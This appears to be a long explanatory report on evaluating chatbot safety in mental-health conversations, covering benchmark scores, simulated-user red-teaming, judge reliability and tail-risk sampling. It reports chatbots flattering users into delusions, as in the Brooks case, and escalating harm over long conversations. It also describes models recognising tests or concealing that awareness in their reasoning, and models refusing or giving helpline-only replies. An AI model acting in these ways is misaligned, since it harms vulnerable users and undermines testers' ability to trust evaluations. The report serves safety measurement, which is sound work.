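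OpenAI used a similar precaution in a different area. One test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used prompts that attacker models wrote to trick the chatbot into giving dangerous answers. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data.

A model can indirectly learn a test for sensitive conversations even if none of the test cases appear in training, because OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to measure it. If a taxonomy is wrong about what helps a manic user, the model will learn the mistake and score well for repeating it. Only people who use a different definition of what helps, or who track what happens to users, are likely to notice.

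Outsiders can check an open benchmark such as MentalHealthBench, but its conversations may end up in the training data of any later model. A private test stays out of training data for longer, but the public has to trust the company's report of the results.

### OpenAI's results from October 2025

OpenAI built a test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations for each of its three categories. A judge graded the August 15, 2025 version of GPT-5 and an updated version from October 3. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

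| Category | Judge's score, August model | Judge's score, October model | Fall in failures, according to the judge | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% (507 replies) |

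The judge's scores changed by far more than sampling noise could explain. With 1,000 conversations, a score of 92% has a margin of error of less than two points. The August scores were low partly because hard cases were selected. The self-harm category, which OpenAI had already worked on for some time, started from a much higher score and improved least.

The clinicians also preferred the new model, but by a smaller margin. Their comparison has a different baseline, so the last two columns needn't match, but they are still hard to reconcile. If the clinicians had graded the same conversations by the same standard as the judge, the October model's 3% failure rate on the emotional reliance test would be 42% lower than GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o would have failed about 5%. A score of 95% for GPT-4o is hard to believe, given its record of flattering users and the August model's score of 50%. The clinicians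 probably applied a stricter or broader standard than the judge, or graded harder conversations.

OpenAI reports only the relative drop in undesired replies, not how many replies the clinicians disliked. If they had objected to 50% of GPT-4o's replies in conversations about psychosis and mania (an invented figure), they would still have objected to about 30% of the new model's.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, and some wrote ideal replies or advised on the approach as well as grading. That makes the results less independent than an outside evaluation, though clinicians who know the company's policies may grade more consistently. The company separately estimated improvements of 65% to 80% in live traffic.

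The addendum to the GPT-5 system card reports the same tests to three decimal places, with scores of 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health. Its two sets of self-harm scores don't match the announcement. The score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 on conversations about a user's intent, and from 0.805 to 0.890 on requests for instructions. The 77% and 91% in the announcement presumably come from another set of conversations.

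### Later scores and saturation

A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI's old standard set of tests for forbidden content had already reached this point. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said recent models were almost perfect on that set. It planned to stop publishing the set and report only the harder Production Benchmarks, introduced earlier with ChatGPT agent.

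The new tests for mental health and emotional reliance soon approached the same point. At a score of 97%, a test of 1,000 conversations has only 30 failures, some of which may be mistakes by the judge. By April 2026, OpenAI's published table of challenging prompts no longer included either category. The company measured them with simulated users instead, partly because its earlier methods had reached saturation.

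Self-harm stayed in the table. The April card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August, give these scores:

| System card | Model | Self-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.926 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.961 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.987 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.959 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.846 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 0.844 |
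| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.875 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.934 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.932 |

The two halves of the table are not comparable. OpenAI changes its policies, judges and test conversations over time, and it warns against comparing scores from different cards. In August it also tested the models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way. Comparisons within a card are fairer, since OpenAI reruns the older models. In those comparisons, updates to GPT-5.5 Instant between its release and June cut its failure rate from 15.6% to 6.3%, and the GPT-5.6 models kept most of that improvement.

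Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on the self-harm set tripled from 1.3% to 4.1%. OpenAI says most of the declines in performance in that table were not statistically significant. If this decline is one of them, the set probably contains fewer than about 250 conversations, assuming the models' failures are independent. A set that small can't reliably detect a tripling of the failure rate in a model that rarely fails.

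Scores on the tests for users under 18 had more room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm but only 0.808 on eating disorders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, and eating disorders was one of its two largest gains.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the challenging prompts for adults. The card adds conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to combine several hints. GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on these. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, included MentalHealthBench alongside the older tests.

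New tests like these keep the scores informative, but they make it harder to follow progress over several years. A developer can partly solve this by keeping a fixed set of older conversations and running every new model on both the old set and the new tests. Old models also have to remain available, because nobody can find out how a deleted model would have done on a better test.

### Policy violations and actual help

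OpenAI's announcement describes 92% as the share of replies that comply with the behaviour the company wants. The addendum gives 0.926 for the same test but calls the measure *not_unsafe*, meaning the reply contained nothing the company's policy forbids. These are different standards. In the example about the sister, refusing to discuss personal matters and suggesting a lunch visit would both count as "not unsafe", although only the suggestion is useful to the user.

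In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health scores measure whether the model broke a policy, not "whether the response helps versus harms the user." A developer who trains a model to maximise the not_unsafe score could end up with a model that answers every sad message with a helpline number.

The narrower measure may be worth keeping because clinicians may agree on whether a reply encouraged a delusion even if they disagree about the best way to comfort someone, and a developer needs a clear standard for blocking a launch. A measure that mixes harm and help can also give a dangerous reply a good score because it is well written. The objection to not_unsafe is strongest when it is the only measure.

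OpenAI has partly answered it. For GPT-6 Astra, it renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and reported it next to a measure of how helpfully the model answers legitimate requests. The new model did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. But the safe completion rate still counts replies and actions that the policy doesn't forbid, even if they aren't good.

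Rubrics measure more of what makes a reply good. Fierce Healthcare reports that 262 physicians helped build HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 unique criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Criteria can add or subtract points, as in the example above, so a model loses marks for omitting something important as well as for saying something harmful.

Rubrics tend to favour long replies, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1's replies averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5 before the correction (64.2 to 63.1) but lower after it (50.9 to 57.7). Length matters even more in a crisis, because someone who is panicking may not read 4,000 characters.

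HealthBench also supports *worst-of-several* scoring, in which the tester has a model answer the same conversation several times and counts only the lowest score. If a model gives a terrible reply to a certain message 2% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss it, but the worst of 16 attempts will be terrible 28% of the time. Such replies barely change the average score but sharply lower the worst-of-16 score. The method suits rare and serious failures, but it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of good replies as terrible, 28% of conversations will appear to contain a terrible reply even if the model is perfect.

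Few of HealthBench's conversations concern mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) picked out 610 of them with the help of clinicians and used three judge models to grade 20 chatbots. The best models were statistically tied, so a developer couldn't use the set to choose among them. The results also showed how often models refused to answer. A measure like not_unsafe would count those refusals as successes.

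MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts, covers more of the range between everyday stress and emergencies. OpenAI says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and applied the same broad criteria to every conversation. MentalHealthBench has 5,262 weighted criteria, about four per conversation.

Another way to separate help from harm is to score them independently. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues did this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which tested ten models in simulated conversations on subjects from learning to emotional support. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm but 15.9 points for helpfulness, a difference that a combined score would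 have hidden. Experts' majority ratings matched the judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667.

### Independent tests of crisis replies

Outside researchers have generally reported worse results than the companies, mostly because their tests required more than avoiding violations. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) covers DistressBench, a test by the data company Scale AI. In about 35% of its conversations, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised that the user was in crisis but didn't refer them to help such as a suicide hotline. They tended to offer sympathy instead, especially in longer conversations.

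A sympathetic reply without a hotline number may not break any policy, so this result is consistent with a not_unsafe score above 90%. Such a reply isn't always bad, either, because a user who has just said they called the hotline and found it useless may need something else. But a chatbot that leaves out the referral in a third of crisis conversations will fail to give it to some people who would have used it.

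Some researchers use an even stricter standard, which a chatbot meets only if it satisfies every requirement. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review of published tests that appears on a wellbeing app's website, reports that none of 29 mental health chatbots met such a standard for responding to a crisis. If a standard has ten requirements and a chatbot meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 35% of the time. The finding shows that the chatbots' responses were incomplete, but not how many of the chatbots were dangerous.

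Moen also describes a consumer health chatbot that displayed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate for similar ones could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. Even 58% would be poor for a feature meant to appear in such cases. In another test, GPT-4o missed the danger in a factual question from someone who had just lost a job, and gave information that could have helped them harm themselves.

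For medical questions, the best independent numbers come from a study by Rachel Draelos and others, summarised in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). The researchers put 222 questions, written to sound like real patients, to four chatbots, and sixteen physicians graded the 888 answers. They rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. They rated many more as "problematic", from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Claude's failure rate is about four times as high if problematic answers are counted instead of unsafe ones. With 222 answers per model, the 95% range for unsafe answers is about 3% to 9% for Claude and 10% to 19% for GPT-4o, so the difference is probably real.

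These questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, and were not limited to emergencies. The study is still relevant to rare conversations because its questions sounded ordinary. If 5% to 13.5% of the answers were unsafe in 2025 or early 2026, a developer can't assume that a chatbot fails only when a user is in an extreme state.

For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals, who produced 2,000 evaluations of answers to patients' questions. Real patients often combine symptoms, worries about treatment and emotional needs in one message, so the answers had to be both cautious and sensitive. Multiple-choice medical tests, which were common before then, can't measure these qualities.

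Even a large collection of such tests doesn't show how often chatbots harm people. SmarterArticles also describes a review of mental health harms from chatbots, published in August 2026, which narrowed 3,137 papers to 119 and found 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

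## Testing long conversations with simulated users

Most of the tests described so far grade a single reply to a prewritten conversation. This works when one reply can cause harm by itself, for example by describing a suicide method. But delusions and emotional reliance usually grow over many exchanges, so developers also need to test long conversations in which the model and the user respond to each other.

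### Why a fixed transcript is a weak test

In a fixed-transcript test, the model writes the last reply in an existing conversation, and a judge grades it. Another model wrote the earlier replies. In real use, the chatbot writes every reply itself, and each one influences what the user says next.

In one example from *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a manic user describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep. The chatbot's enthusiasm encourages the user to do more and sleep even less. In another, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks for reassurance about contamination and gets it. The relief is brief, but the user learns from it to ask again. A judge who saw only one of those reassuring replies might well call it kind.

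Suppose a user can be either unsure of a false belief or convinced of it. The chatbot's failure rate is then

P(unsure) × *f*(unsure) + P(convinced) × *f*(convinced),

where P is how often the user is in each state and *f* is how often the chatbot fails in that state. A fixed transcript measures *f* for the tested model, but P depends on the model that wrote the earlier replies.

Testing a chatbot on transcripts written by another model can miss most of its failures. Suppose a chatbot endorses the belief in 20% of its replies to an unsure user and 60% of its replies to a convinced one, and a single endorsement is enough to convince the user (all invented figures). If a careful older model wrote the transcripts, the users in them are still unsure, and the test gives a failure rate of 20%. In live conversations, the chatbot has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding an endorsement in its first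 ten replies to an unsure user. In the other 89% of conversations, the user becomes convinced, and the chatbot then endorses the belief in 60% of its replies.

Transcripts can also make a test too hard. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its offline tests as typically very long conversations that contain undesired replies from past models. A new model might do badly in them even if its own replies would never have led the conversation to that point. Such tests are still useful because they measure whether a model can recover. Anthropic also tests recovery, by having models continue real past conversations. These have the advantage of user messages written by a real person, but that person can't react to the new model's reply.

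### Do safeguards weaken as conversations get longer?

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. The company published no figures on how large the decline was. In October it said that safeguards held up better in long conversations with an updated GPT-5, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

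The best-documented long conversation is between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, during which Brooks developed a delusion about saving the world in May 2025. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the US National Security Agency. It had also persuaded him that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die.

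Adler ran some of the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published that March to study users' emotional well-being. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique, Futurism reports. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* gives the sample size for the 85% figure as 200 messages. If Adler chose them at random, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A classifier that often flags single messages wrongly could still identify a conversation like this one by the share of messages it flags.

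These percentages don't show that ChatGPT got worse as the conversation went on, because they don't compare the first days with the last. If ChatGPT agreed with 85% of what Brooks said from the start, the problem was ordinary sycophancy, and the length of the conversation only allowed it to do more harm. OpenAI had withdrawn its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o at the end of April, but the version it restored was also too flattering.

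Long conversations differ from short ones in ways other than length. A user's messages may become more extreme, which makes them harder to answer well, and people who write thousands of messages probably differ from people who stop after five. A developer could isolate the effect of length by giving a chatbot the same worrying message at the start of a conversation, after 50 harmless exchanges and after 500. Any decline in its replies would then come from length alone. Replacing the 50 harmless exchanges with 50 in which the chatbot flatters the user would show how much its own earlier replies matter.

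### How a simulated conversation works

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person and reacts to whatever the tested model writes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The details vary from one developer to another, but a test of this kind could run as follows:

1. The tester writes a persona and a hidden state. The persona might be a man who wants to put his savings into a machine that ends droughts. The hidden state is what he knows but hasn't mentioned, such as that he has stopped taking his medication and hasn't slept for three days.
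2. The simulated user writes a first message, perhaps a request for help with a patent application.
3. The tested model replies. It sees only the conversation, so it has to work out the rest.
4. The simulated user reacts. If the chatbot praises the machine, he says he will resign tomorrow. If it asks how he has been sleeping, he may admit the truth or get annoyed.
5. The last two steps repeat until a stopping rule applies. The conversation might end after a fixed number of turns, when the user decides to leave or when the chatbot makes a serious mistake.
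6. A judge reads the transcript and grades every reply from the tested model.

The instructions given to a simulated user affect the result at least as much as the persona does. A simulated user told to behave like a typical manic person will produce a different failure rate from one told to make the chatbot fail. The second is a form of automated *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

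Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this work. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Petri helps researchers discover ways a model can fail, and Bloom helps them measure those failures. Petri lets the simulated user rewind the conversation and try a different message. This helps find failures but, like worst-of-several scoring, makes them look more frequent than they are.

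### Scoring every reply

OpenAI's fixed tests grade only the model's last reply, so a model that encouraged a delusion in its twelfth reply and corrected itself by the fiftieth would have passed. In its simulated conversations, the judge grades every reply, and the published score is the share of replies that don't violate policy.

A high score per reply can still leave many conversations with a failure. If 99% of a model's replies are acceptable and its failures are independent, the chance of getting through 50 replies without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The other 39% of conversations contain at least one bad reply:

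| Acceptable replies | Conversations with a failure, 10 replies | 50 replies | 200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

Failures usually aren't independent, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion once is likely to do it again. If 99% of replies are good in a test of 50-reply conversations, the share of conversations containing a failure could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if every reply in the conversations with failures is bad, and 50% if no conversation has more than one bad reply. A developer should therefore report the share of conversations with a failure as well as the share of bad replies.

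Neither number measures how serious a failure is. A chatbot that gives 49 good replies and then helps write a farewell note scores 98%, the same as one whose only bad reply in 50 is a clumsy remark.

Replies within a conversation also resemble each other, which makes the test effectively smaller than it looks. If each conversation has *m* replies and the correlation between their grades is *ρ*, then *N* replies provide about as much information as

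*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 50 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, a test with 1,000 graded replies is worth about 39 independent replies. Adding more conversations helps far more than making each one longer, although long ones are still necessary for finding problems that take time to develop.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI calls these tests dynamic benchmarks and uses "realistic, yet adversarial" simulated users. They cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, and from the company's July and August cards for GPT-5.6:

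| System card | Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.985 | 0.976 | 0.947 |
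| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.905 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

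As with the fixed tests, only scores from the same card are comparable. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.924 for self-harm in May and 0.816 in August. If these scores were comparable, they would mean its failure rate had more than doubled.

In the July card, OpenAI reports that 18% of GPT-5.5's replies about mental health broke policy, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. For self-harm, the share rose from 2.3% to 13.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol reversed the increase for mental health but not for self-harm, where the smaller Terra model did much better than Sol.

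The August results are the best evidence that simulated users can find problems that fixed conversations miss. On OpenAI's fixed set of challenging self-harm prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the model it replaced, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. With simulated users, the share of bad replies rose from 3.3% for the old model to 9.9% for the new one, an increase OpenAI says is statistically significant. But when OpenAI tried the new model on real users before the launch, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy, having made a similar promise in May about a similar gap.

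One possible explanation is that the trial with real users was too small. About 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a million messages would include around 500 such messages. If the failure rate in replies to them rose from 0.5% to 1.5% (invented figures), the number of bad replies would rise from about 2.5 to 7.5, which could easily be chance. With 100 million messages, it would rise from 250 to 750, which OpenAI would almost certainly notice. The card doesn't give the size of the trial.

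The simulated users may also push the model into situations that real people rarely create, and OpenAI tests the model without the safeguards that can block a bad reply in ChatGPT. In either case, the model has still become weaker, but fewer users would be affected than the benchmark suggests.

OpenAI doesn't say how long the simulated conversations are, so it's hard to tell from the scores how many conversations contained a violation. If each had ten replies, a score of 0.901 could mean that anywhere from 10% to 99% of conversations contained one. If failures were independent, the figure would be 65%.

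### The *Nature Medicine* study of 810 conversations

The most detailed public test of this kind is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built with Petri and describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

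Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character and try to provoke a safety failure without ever directly asking for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, with one user message and one reply per turn. Judge models then scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk, including an overall score for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

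The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Their replies also depended on what the user wanted. Users with OCD mostly got safe replies unless they sought emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. When mentally healthy simulated users made the same six kinds of request, the scores were significantly lower.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but Grok was an exception. Averages understate how often something went wrong. For a later experiment, the researchers selected conversations that continued after a reply scored at least 7. They found 482 among the 720 conversations (67%) with the eight chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two among the 90 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

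Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because it also simulated the users and scored the individual turns, while a related Claude model scored whole conversations. The researchers found that judges tend to be more lenient towards replies from the same model. When GPT-5 simulated the users and judged the replies instead, Claude's average score rose to 1.9. The researchers say this check rules out favouritism as the reason for Claude's lead, but they compared Claude's new score with the other chatbots' scores from the original test. Having GPT-5 test all nine chatbots would have been a cleaner check.

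Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: consistently low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery, in which the chatbot started to go wrong and then improved. Grading only the last reply would miss the early failures in the recovery group.

The scores may have risen because the simulated users were trying to provoke a failure and had more opportunities as the conversation went on, so the rise doesn't prove that the chatbots' safeguards wore out. To see what was driving the scores, the researchers took the first reply that scored 7 or more in each of 482 conversations. They had a model rewrite the preceding user message more calmly, then let the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much safer, so the chatbots' replies depended heavily on what the user had just said.

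In another experiment, researchers kept the user's message but replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, then let the same chatbot continue the conversation. Its next reply was also safer on average, and over the following five turns its score stayed about 0.4 points lower than in the original version, a small effect on a ten-point scale. This shows that a chatbot's own replies influence the rest of the conversation, which a fixed transcript can't capture. But a single correction usually won't fix a conversation that has started to go wrong.

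These experiments weren't in the original manuscript. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that rising scores alone didn't establish a loop between user and chatbot, because a model might escalate regardless of how the user responded. The reviewer also worried that in conversations that stopped early, the chatbot might have corrected itself if the simulated user had kept going. The researchers continued those conversations to ten turns, which made almost no difference.

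Another reviewer asked whether the study expected too much, because most people would also reassure a friend with OCD. Weilnhammer and colleagues reply that a chatbot is always available and many users see it as authoritative, so it shouldn't repeat harmful patterns just because untrained people do. Their reply seems right for a user who asks for reassurance forty times a day, since few friends would keep answering, but it is less clear that a single reassuring answer should count against the model.

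### Do simulated users behave like real people?

Evidence from ordinary medical advice suggests that simulated users can be easier for chatbots to talk to than real ones. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. They note that developers often test such chatbots on simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate, whereas real patients varied in how they communicated and expressed emotion. According to a commentary in BMJ Future Health (2026), chatbots are much better at diagnosing simulated patients than real ones, who may leave out important symptoms and add distracting details.

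Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the lab, but with less than 35% accuracy when people described the same kind of problem in conversation. Accuracy in recommending what to do fell from about 56% to 44%. Someone in a mental health crisis may be even harder to understand than someone with an ordinary medical question, though the study didn't test this.

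For SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated whether they could imagine a real person sending the simulated messages to a chatbot. Of their ratings, 44% were "reads as genuine", 36% were broadly plausible, and 1% were "clearly artificial". The doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, so they could judge whether the wording was believable but not whether a real person would behave that way over ten turns. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

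The same doctors rated how harmful the chatbots' replies were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same reply. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the doctors agreed only weakly, and the judge's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in a doctor's ratings. One of the psychiatrists who designed the study agreed with the judge more closely when rating whole conversations, but he wasn't an independent rater.

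The judge that scored individual turns also read each exchange without the rest of the conversation, so it might rate advice on cancelling a lease as harmless even if the user had hinted at suicide five messages earlier. Another judge read each full conversation, and its scores broadly agreed with the turn scores, but the researchers acknowledge that the turn scores leave out the effect of context.

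How simulated users respond to the chatbot matters most for this kind of test, but there is much less evidence on that. A language model playing a manic person may calm down after one sensible reply because developers have trained it to be reasonable, whereas a real manic person might argue for an hour or switch to another chatbot. Simulated users who calm down too easily will make cautious replies look more effective than they are, and ones told to keep pushing may make every reply look ineffective.

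Researchers could check whether simulated users behave like real ones by using conversations that real users have agreed to share. They would cut off each conversation partway through, have the simulated user write the next message, and compare it with what the person actually wrote. One comparison would not be enough to judge the simulation, because people can respond to the same reply in many ways. But over several hundred conversations, realistic simulated users should escalate, change the subject and accept help about as often as the real ones.

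Real conversations can also be much longer than simulated ones. A reviewer of the SIM-VAIL study pointed out that some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Assuming an average of 300 words per exchange, Brooks's transcripts contain over 3,000 turns, more than 300 times the maximum in SIM-VAIL. The researchers also tested the models directly rather than through products such as ChatGPT, which have extra safeguards and may remember past conversations. They describe their results as a minimum level of risk in conversations about mental health. Real conversations may include at least as many kinds of failure, but simulated users who try to provoke failures could easily produce a higher failure rate than real people would.

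A model might also behave better because it recognises the test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case among 810 conversations in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited. By the rule of three, the true rate is below about 0.4%, assuming the judge would have noticed such cases. But a chatbot can recognise a test without mentioning it to the user, and the models in the study are now old.

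More recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can also check that reasoning for signs that the model recognizes a test. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for thoughts about how it will be graded or monitored, and lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment evaluations. This check is becoming less dependable because GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, so it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

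## Estimating the chance of a bad reply too rare to observe

A test usually collects one reply to each message. But a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a message that got a safe reply in the test may get a harmful one from the same model after release. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how likely that is without waiting for it to happen.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

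In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models with safety training 313 harmful requests from a public test set. The requests contained no tricks for getting round the models' safeguards. Each model answered each request once by always choosing the most likely next word, then 10,000 times with the usual randomness. A small judge model classified the replies as harmful or not.

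| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B handled more than 98% of the requests safely when judged by single replies, but it eventually gave a harmful reply to almost three quarters of them as it gave more replies to each request. It gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 replies per request.

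The judge may have flagged some of these requests by mistake, since it checked 10,000 replies to each. But if it wrongly flags safe replies at the same rate for every model, mistakes can account for at most 17.9% of requests, the share counted against Olmo-3-7B. Most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore probably real.

Jones and colleagues define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If that probability is one in 10,000, the prompt will almost certainly pass a test that samples one reply, but there is a 63% chance of at least one bad reply in 10,000 attempts.

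Direct sampling soon requires a very large number of replies. The experiment sampled 3.13 million from each model. Even if none of 10,000 replies to a prompt is bad, the rule of three only puts the prompt's elicitation probability below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of replies by taking them from a different model, one that misbehaves more often, and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues make this less safe version by shifting the original model's activations while it writes, which requires no retraining. For each reply, they calculate how likely the original model was to write it and how likely the less safe version was. The ratio of these two probabilities is the reply's weight. The estimate is

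elicitation probability ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *k* is the number of replies, *h*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the judge considers reply *xᵢ* harmful and 0 if not, *p*(*xᵢ*) is the original model's probability of writing it and *q*(*xᵢ*) is the less safe version's.

Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot has only three possible replies (all the numbers are invented). The tester takes 100 replies from the less safe version:

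| Reply | Chance from original model | Chance from less safe version | Weight | Expected number in 100 replies | Total weight counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how he has been sleeping | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 50 | 0 (not harmful) |
| Agrees that they are spying | 0.009% | 30% | 0.0003 | 30 | 0.009 |
| Suggests confronting them | 0.001% | 20% | 0.00005 | 20 | 0.001 |

The total is 0.01, and dividing it by 100 gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This matches the true rate, which is the sum of 0.009% and 0.001%. A real sample would give a slightly different estimate, such as 0.000108 if it had 33 replies of the second kind and 18 of the third. A tester who used the original model would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

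The method is unbiased. A harmful reply *x* turns up with probability *q*(*x*) and then counts for *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so its average contribution is *q*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*). Adding up these contributions over all the harmful replies gives the probability the tester wants. This works with any less safe version that can produce every harmful reply the original can.

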